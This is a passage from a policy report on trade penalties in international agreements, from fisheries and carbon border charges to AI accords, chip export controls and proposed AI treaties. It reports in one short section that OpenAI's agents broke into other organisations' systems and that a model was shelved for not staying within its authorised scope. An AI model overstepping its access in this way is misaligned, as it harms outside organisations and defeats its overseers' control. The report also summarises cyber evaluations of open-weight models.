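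A recommendation by ICCAT (2023) cites evidence that many owners fishing illegally had re-flagged their vessels, partly to escape ICCAT's trade measures. A ban on Honduran tuna could therefore change how Honduras behaves while the same ships kept fishing under another flag. Re-flagging is the easiest form of relocation, since the owner has to move only the registration. Nobody knows what share of the catch moved this way, so a leakage rate can't be calculated.

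The 2004 American rule dealt with this by penalising ships as well as countries. It banned imports from vessels on the commission's list of suspected illegal fishers, and from large vessels missing from its list of authorised ones. Changing flags does not lift the ban on a ship that stays on the first list. But owners can still sell their catch to countries that don't check, and officials have to keep track of ships that change their names.

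The commission for Antarctic waters used a similar system for toothfish, a valuable species that illegal vessels were catching in large numbers. Sellers need papers that trace each catch. IATTC's *Trade Restrictions and RFMO Membership*, a presentation for the tuna commission of the eastern Pacific, reports an initial price premium of 100%, which later fell to 40% or less. Catches dropped, Namibia and Vanuatu joined, and Belize began to cooperate. China, Mauritius and Seychelles cooperated with the document scheme. The presentation still calls trade restrictions imperfect because there is "always another flag, market". It does not compare toothfish with similar fisheries where governments did not restrict trade, so other causes could explain part of the change.

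### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge could eventually provide better statistics than any of these cases. It covers only some goods, such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, so researchers can compare covered and uncovered goods before and after it began. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. They owe money on goods imported since January 2026, but the EU will not start selling them the necessary certificates until February 2027.

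The paying phase has covered less than a full year of trade, which is too short to measure lasting trade diversion. Importers had reason to build up stocks before January 2026, so a fall in European imports afterwards might reflect those stocks. Researchers will also need data on individual plants. If a steelmaker sends output from its cleanest mill to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere, European imports look cleaner while world emissions stay the same.

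The EU's carbon border charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The exporting country then keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025, Turkey passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading, and China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both moves are consistent with this incentive, but neither proves that the charge caused them. China's carbon market opened in 2021, and the Chinese government had planned to include heavy industry well before the EU adopted the charge. Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt the EU's climate rules on joining.

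These responses would still be a modest success for a charge that, according to Nordhaus's model, would do little. But the model is about whether a country will adopt a high common carbon price, and a government can reduce what its exporters owe the EU with a much lower price on a few industries.

### How many agreements use trade measures

The World Trade Organization (WTO) counts more than 250 multilateral environmental agreements in force, about 20 of which contain provisions that can affect trade. Only some of these restrict trade with non-parties. The rest include, for example, permit systems that apply mainly to trade between members. The Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention on waste both restrict trade with non-parties, and almost every country has joined them.

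Differences in membership between agreements with and without trade measures can't be attributed to the measures alone, because negotiators choose where to use them. They are more likely to agree on a ban if the harmful product crosses borders, customs officers can recognise it and members already make up most of the market. These conditions also make an agreement easier to run. The ban on CFCs met all of them, but the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs did not.

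The bias can also run the other way, because governments may add a penalty when they expect many countries to stay out, as the tuna commission did after persuasion failed. Agreements with penalties would then have worse records than those without, even if the penalties helped. A simple count can't show which bias is larger, and with so few agreements, one or two unusual cases would change the result.

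### Limits under world trade law

WTO rules generally forbid members from banning each other's goods or treating similar products from different members differently. Exceptions allow measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, as long as a government doesn't discriminate without good reason or use them to covertly protect its own companies. A penalty is therefore safest under these rules when it depends on what a country or company does rather than on whether the country has signed a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions fit this principle because they exempt non-parties that comply with its controls.

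A recommendation by ICCAT, the tuna commission, allows trade restrictions only after other measures have failed and requires them to be fair, transparent and consistent with WTO agreements. The presentation on fisheries bodies notes that trade tribunals had often ruled against restrictions but had also described what would be acceptable. According to IATTC, the WTO's secretariat has called the tuna and toothfish measures appropriate. That opinion does not bind the judges in a dispute, so a government that copies these measures for another product still runs some legal risk.

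## AI market and chip data: who stands outside and how far behind

The AI accords in place in late 2026 include no trade penalties. They mostly cover how companies test and supervise their models, not how much they build or sell, so members lose little business to outsiders. The main restrictions on AI trade are the US controls on selling advanced chips to China, which apply regardless of membership in any accord.

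### Who has signed what

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI. Amazon's founder, the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, and executives from the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*).

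| Accord | In | Out | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft; all Chinese developers | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (signatories in August 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta; the main Chinese developers | Documentation and copyright policy; for the most capable models, assess risks and go ahead only if they are acceptable |
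| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (signatories in early 2025) | 20 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Publish risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK | China; most of Europe | Protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption |
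| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Everyone else | Warnings about serious AI incidents, still under discussion in mid-November 2026 |

A company can join one agreement and stay outside another. Meta and Microsoft both signed the Seoul commitments. Meta also signed the White House Accord but refused to sign the EU code, while Microsoft signed the code but not the Accord.

The Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code both include a promise to stop. Under the code, a company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the large-scale risks acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, and no one can penalise it for setting them high or ignoring them. The White House Accord is not legally enforceable either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing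 method. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, was no longer its chief executive by mid-November, but the accord commits "each of our companies", so his departure alone does not release Nvidia.

A company that refuses to sign the EU code must still comply with the AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Following the code is one way to show compliance. The Act's heaviest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Some strong models from outside the code fall below that threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi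 K2.5 and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, two leading Chinese models of last winter. The European Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to make that decision itself.

The San Francisco Declaration covers the hardware behind AI. Its list of signatories does not include Taiwan, where Nvidia has its most advanced chips made, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print them. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

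The US–China dialogue had produced less by then. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents. By 16 November the channel was still not operating, and communication relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later. The plans for the talks covered warnings, ways of testing advanced systems and potential misuse, but VOA mentions no limit on what either country may build.

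### Open-weight models and outsiders

Most measurements of outsiders' lag compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The division between open and closed models differs from the one between outsiders and members.

OpenAI and Google have signed the White House Accord, and both have released open-weight models. Alibaba has not signed it and keeps some of its models closed. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments and makes the open-weight GLM models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

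For Chinese developers, the divide between open and closed models roughly matches the divide between outsiders and signatories. On Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a reasonable guide to how far Chinese outsiders trail the White House signatories, but not to where Microsoft or Amazon stand.

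An accord has less control over an open-weight model after its release, because the developer cannot withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards. An outsider that later joins could promise to control its next model but not copies of the last one. A White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

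### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, the open-weight model was four months behind.

The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released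 five months earlier.

Open-weight models trailed by eight points on average. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points amount to about seven months of progress. The same data therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on how lag is defined.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured only cyber skills. It matched two Chinese models with older closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The tests were 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. One network required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

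On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, a harder test, it got about as far as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the lag as four to seven months. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was within that range on the short tasks, where it was five months behind, but not on the network. There it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so it was more than seven months behind.

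AISI measures the lag on the day a model comes out, whereas Epoch AI averages it over every day, including the wait for the next model. If an open-weight developer releases a model every three months, each four months behind the leaders on its release date, AISI's method gives a lag of four months. The lag then grows to seven months before the next release, so Epoch AI's method gives an average of five and a half.

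Other estimates use different tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page (yaroslavvb, 2026), used another general index and put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects Epoch's work on the subject.

| Source and date | Model | Compared on | Lag in months |
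|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model, average since 2023 | General index | 3 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model, average since January | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Another general index | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 |
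| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tasks | 5 on short tasks, over 7 on a simulated network |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

These figures do not show whether outsiders are catching up. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from its 2025 range of six to ten months, but Epoch AI found that the general lag had grown slightly, from three months to four. The October figure is higher than most of AISI's, but it comes from a different test. CAISI's and AISI's estimates for the same DeepSeek model differ by about three months, which is as large as most of the changes over time.

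The true lag is probably at the upper end of these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured in two closed models, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it still significantly weaker than the newest cyber-capable models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

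A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Mozilla sometimes publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

The lag is also only a rough guide to how long outsiders would take to catch up, because they learn partly from members. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and according to The Decoder, Kimi K3's weak cyber results lend some support to the accusation. If distillation matters as much as he suggests, a pause by members would leave outsiders with no newer models to copy, and their progress would slow as they approached the level where members had stopped.

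### Who uses outsiders' models

Usage data cover only parts of the market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests sent through OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 1% of the traffic in late 2024, but averaged about 13% over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so Chinese developers' share of the whole market is probably smaller.

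Downloads are another partial measure of the market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models over a year and American developers for just under 16%. These figures leave out closed models, which the public can't download. They also don't show how many people use each model, because one download may serve many users or none, and an automated system can download the same file repeatedly.

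Both studies predate the strongest Chinese models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that customers did no valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid growth. This is a judgement about what the models can do, not a measure of sales.

The outsiders' models are cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Moonshot also offers Kimi K3 for much less than the premium American models it competes with, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

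Outside developers do not need their own data centres to serve these customers. Epoch AI's data include versions of Moonshot's and Z.ai's models that two American companies, Fireworks and Together, run for their own customers. If demand for Moonshot's Kimi rises, American cloud companies can meet it with American-owned chips. An open-weight developer only has to publish a file to expand, without building a plant as a CFC producer had to, so the outsiders' supply elasticity in the earlier leakage formula is high.

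With the same illustrative elasticities as before (2 for outsiders' supply and 0.5 for demand), a 13% market share gives a leakage rate of about 34%, and a 30% share gives 55%. No one has measured these elasticities for AI. The formula also assumes that members hold their total output down together, but under the present accords, a customer that one signatory turns away can go to another.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

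OpenAI restricted itself several times in 2026 after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 18 August it announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

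No published study establishes whether customers moved to outsiders as a result. The August pause is a poor test because it stopped training while OpenAI's existing models stayed on the market, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. Any effect would come later, if the pause delayed or weakened OpenAI's next models.

The shelved release is closer to a real cut in supply, but it is also hard to study. Customers who wanted a better model could buy one from Anthropic or Google, both signatories. Kimi K3 had come out in July and GLM-5.3 soon afterwards, so Chinese developers would probably have gained customers that autumn anyway. OpenAI also withheld the model from everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. To produce an AI study as informative as the British one on bank lending, researchers would need a company to withdraw a model from some countries or industries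 while still selling it in others, and they would need usage records for its competitors in both.

### The chip controls as a trade measure

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has refused most of those licences. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the United States restricted those in 2023 and 2025. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds, which would make part of the ban more like an export tax.

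These controls resemble the ozone treaty's export ban, but a country could escape that ban by joining the treaty or complying with its limits. China cannot get the chips by signing an AI accord or by testing its models in a particular way. The controls can slow an outsider down, but they give it no reason to become a member, because in the joining game a penalty that a country suffers whether it joins or not has no effect on its choice.

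American export controls have cost Nvidia less than its former sales in China would suggest, because demand elsewhere more than made up for the lost business. Customers in China accounted for about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue of $108 billion for a single quarter while assuming no sales to Chinese data centres, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. The Chinese government also contributed to the lost sales by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

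### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Some chips reach China anyway. Gomes describes a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips.

The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The network would account for only about 4% of that middle estimate, so either most smuggling went undetected or the estimate is too high.

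Enforcement was still in dispute two years later, in November 2026, when Trump ordered action against companies suspected of illegally sending Nvidia's chips to China. It was the third time that year he had authorised such a step. His commerce secretary reportedly opposed the order (Business Today, *Nvidia chip row effect?*).

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, which has largely been legal because the controls focus on where chips are shipped. According to research that Gomes cites, public cloud companies offered AI chips in 30 countries, and just over half of the regions where they did so were outside the United States and China. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia's chips. Renting moves the activity outside the rule, as when a bank books a loan through a foreign branch.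 Rentals do not appear in customs records, and nobody has published a reliable total.

Gomes argues that restrictions like these push activity into places with less oversight. The smuggling case supports this, as does a survey he cites in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools. But both show only that evasion happens. To judge whether a restriction is worthwhile, one would need to know how much of the restricted activity moved elsewhere and how much stopped.

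### Did the controls slow China or build up its industry?

The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China is the difference in computing power. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes. Epoch AI also estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly 11 times its estimate for China's Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. But American companies had more money to spend, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

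The opposite reading is that Chinese companies learned to train capable models with less computing because chips were scarce. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, less than six months later and with about a tenth of the computing. Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025 despite the controls, as evidence that restricting chips is not enough to prevent very capable models. Some of this efficiency would have come without the controls, because developers everywhere need less computing each year to train a model of a given quality, and distillation may account for more of it.

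Chinese chipmakers also gained a protected market. Both the American and Chinese governments gave Huawei's customers reasons to buy its chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *Bloomberg* reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's limit.

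Both readings may be right, but over different periods, since an export ban hurts most before the outsider has its own industry. China's capability lag averaged three months from 2023 to 2025 and four in early 2026, but this doesn't settle the question. The controls may have had little effect, or they may have stopped China from catching up. Determining which would require an estimate of how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips.

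A chip shortage may also limit how many customers a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its models. A company with limited computing power can train one good model and still be unable to serve millions of customers at home. Releasing the model's weights openly gets around that limit abroad, where other companies supply the chips. It does not help the developer's own service in China, and the foreign host keeps much of the revenue.

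### Pledges that depend on competitors

The clearest effect of competition on AI safety commitments so far has been to weaken the pledges themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it limited that promise to cases where it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed, contain no exception for companies without such a lead.

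Anthropic's policy is better evidence of this effect than governments usually provide, because its condition refers to competitors. But the company changed a written promise rather than calling off a pause, so nobody can say how much additional development the change allowed.

The competitors that matter most for this condition are other signatories. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The gap between Anthropic and Meta equalled about one month of progress at the recent rate and was smaller than the margin of error. China's Kimi K2.6 was more than four points lower. Anthropic's released models would have had no significant lead even if China had stopped building AI, though the company's best unreleased model may have been further ahead.

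If every leading developer adopts the same condition and none is clearly ahead, none will pause first. The EU and Britain had a similar problem with the Basel market risk rules, but they could see whether the United States had adopted them. An AI company has to guess how good its competitors' unreleased models are, and if it overestimates them, it may refuse to pause when its own policy would have required a pause had it guessed correctly.

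The American government has used the same argument about China. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune (2026). He later signed the order, which sets up a voluntary arrangement with American companies.

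## Proposed trade measures for an AI agreement, tested against the earlier cases

Signing an AI accord would not exempt China from the American chip controls, so the controls give it no reason to sign one. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would make access to chips or markets depend on following common rules.

### What outsiders would lose

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by adopting agreed safety standards for civilian AI and showing that its regulators can enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips, models or AI products to those countries.

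The organization could also make these bans a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an outsider would then risk losing its own certificate, so members wouldn't need the will to punish each outsider separately. Trager and colleagues accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

Aviation is one model for the proposed trade measures. The American regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of international safety standards, and China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet those standards. Rules like these are fairly easy to enforce because airliners have registration numbers and have to land.

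*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that covers only chips. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with international safeguards on the largest AI models. Belfield takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. A country that fell short could start buying the chips once it complied.

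The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is less than some existing models used. Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at monitored sites. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese approval, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. If sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, members could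 use sabotage or military strikes.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing used to train AI, and that some weaker countries have not. Finke expects members to press the others to sign, but the paper is about how an agreement should end, and it proposes no trade rule.

| Proposal | Likely outsiders | What they lose | How they get it back |
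|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries with weak AI regulation | Sales of AI-based goods to members; members' chips and models | Certification, and perhaps other conditions |
| Belfield | Countries that do not meet the safeguards, probably including China | Large quantities of advanced chips | Compliance with the safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues | Any country except the United States and China, the founders | AI chips and chipmaking machines; other advanced chips unless specially authorised | Joining and accepting monitoring |
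| Finke | Weaker countries outside NATO | Nothing specified | Not applicable |

Trager and colleagues concede in a footnote that certification alone would probably not be enough for a country to obtain chips, since current export controls also depend on other factors. If the United States kept refusing chips to China after certifying it, China would have no more reason to comply than it has now.

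### Chips

The earlier cases suggest four conditions for an effective trade measure: few companies make the item it covers, inspectors can recognise that item, members control most of the trade in it, and joining gives a country something it could not get outside the agreement.

| Target | Producers | Identification | Members' position without China | Benefit of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Very few | Possible with serial numbers and records | Very strong, but China makes its own | Large until an outsider has good substitutes |
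| Rented computing | A few large providers and many small ones | Depends on providers knowing their customers | Strong | Large, and members can withdraw it quickly |
| Access to models | Few at the frontier | Depends on account checks | Strong only for the best models | The gap between closed and free models |
| Finished AI services | Almost any company | Usually impossible from the product | Large markets, but little control | Potentially large, but hard to withhold from outsiders |

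Advanced chips come closest to meeting all four. By Belfield's count, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could run the scheme. The restricted chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips, so restricting them would leave most of the electronics trade unaffected.

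A customs officer would still find an AI chip harder to recognise than a refrigerator. Scher and colleagues note that the chip's design is distinctive, with large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, but that its outward appearance reveals little. Belfield would give each chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry, starting with reports from six companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the existing American controls need something similar. They depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips, but do not themselves provide a way to do any of this.

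Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is unlikely to sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

An outsider that sees a ban coming might stockpile chips. Belfield thinks this would achieve little, because chips improve so quickly that old ones soon become uncompetitive. That argument holds while members keep developing more capable AI. If they pause, the outsider only has to reach the level at which they stopped, and its stockpiled chips may be good enough for that.

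### Rented computing

A chip ban leaves a gap if non-parties can rent the same chips in a member country. Scher and colleagues would allow this at first, because inspectors would be monitoring the sites anyway, and they suggest banning rentals as a further step.

Rented computing has an advantage over chips as a trade measure because a provider can cut off a customer the same day, while a government can't recall a chip after it has shipped. Members could therefore offer rented computing to a country that had started to comply but had not yet earned their trust, and withdraw it if the country backed out.

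Identifying the customer is harder. A restricted developer could use a shell company, or divide its work among several providers so that each job looked small. Members would need providers to verify customers and share records of large jobs. Data centres in non-member countries would also have to follow the rule, and members could make this a condition of selling them chips.

### Access to models

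A US order in June 2026 showed how hard it is to restrict access to a model. The Department of Commerce told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Access returned on 1 July.

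This failed as a trade measure because users' nationality was hard to identify and because countries gained no advantage by joining, since allies and rivals lost access to the same models. A rule based on where a customer's company is registered would be easier to follow than one based on each user's nationality, especially if companies had time to prepare. Determined outsiders could still buy access through an intermediary.

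Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading developer to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. An accord could offer its members such a guarantee, which many governments would value after June 2026. But if members threaten to cut off access too often, other countries will invest in open-weight models instead.

The benefit is also limited by how much better the best closed models are than those anyone can download. But cutting off access also makes distillation harder, so it could slow outsiders' progress even if their customers barely noticed.

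### Services built on non-compliant models

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose goes much further than the other measures because it covers goods whose supply chains include AI. An engineering company in a certified country might buy bridge designs from a supplier in an uncertified one, and that supplier may have used a model that broke the accord's rules. The drawings would look the same if the supplier had used a permitted model or no AI at all.

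The ozone regime faced this problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, and its experts advised against a ban. An AI rule would be harder to enforce. CFCs left traces in some products, and factories had to buy and store the chemical. But a design, translation or computer program may contain no reliable sign of which model helped produce it, and the supplier can delete its copy of the model before an inspector arrives.

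Members could require suppliers to declare which models they use and allow auditors to check their declarations. This might work for large companies with valuable contracts, and the EU's carbon border charge relies on similar information about how factories make their goods. But an auditor can inspect the equipment and fuel that determine a steel plant's emissions, whereas a supplier can switch AI models within minutes and switch back after the audit.

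Model weights can be downloaded without passing through customs. American companies already run Chinese open-weight models on American chips for American customers, so the service may involve no import. Members could forbid companies on their own territory to host models that had not met the accord's standards, just as they might ban an unsafe product regardless of its origin. That would reach the large commercial hosts, which advertise the models they offer, but not a customer who ran a private copy. Scher and colleagues accept this limit for models already released. They would not try to stop people from using these models and would restrict only large amounts of further training.

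Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls will have to evolve. Their import rule could work in narrower cases where the seller openly offers a named model, or where a product such as a medical device already needs approval. The ozone experts' reasons for rejecting a ban apply more strongly to ordinary goods and services made with the help of AI.

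### When one outsider is enough

A country's share of CFC production was a good guide to the harm it could do. But an accord to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous model could fail even if its members held 95% of the market, because one company in the remaining 5% could build the model.

Suppose ten countries stay out, and each has a 5% chance of building such a model during a pause. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Persuading five of the ten to join would reduce it to about 23%. But if one country has a 30% chance and the rest have almost none, persuading the other nine to join would barely lower the overall chance, however much business they brought with them.

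Scher and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty can still count as a success despite these exceptions. But the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to prevent even one model that they think could kill everyone, so a single exception would defeat its purpose.

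Most dangers are less clear-cut. Woodward and Rogoyski report on the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model. In 41 tasks attacking a browser component, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But on a weakly defended simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Outsiders were far from a dangerous capability by the first test, but already had a crude version of it by the second.

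Market share is still the right measure if the agreement limits something that adds up across countries, such as the electricity that data centres use. Members judging a pause in capabilities need to know how soon the strongest outsider will catch up.

### Catch-up time

Catch-up time depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how fast they move once members stop:

T = g / r

Here g is the number of months outsiders are behind when members stop, and r is the outsiders' pace after that, divided by the frontier's earlier pace. If g is 4, outsiders catch up in four months when r is 1 and in eight months when r is 0.5.

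| Lag when members stop | r = 1 | r = 1/2 | r = 1/3 | r = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

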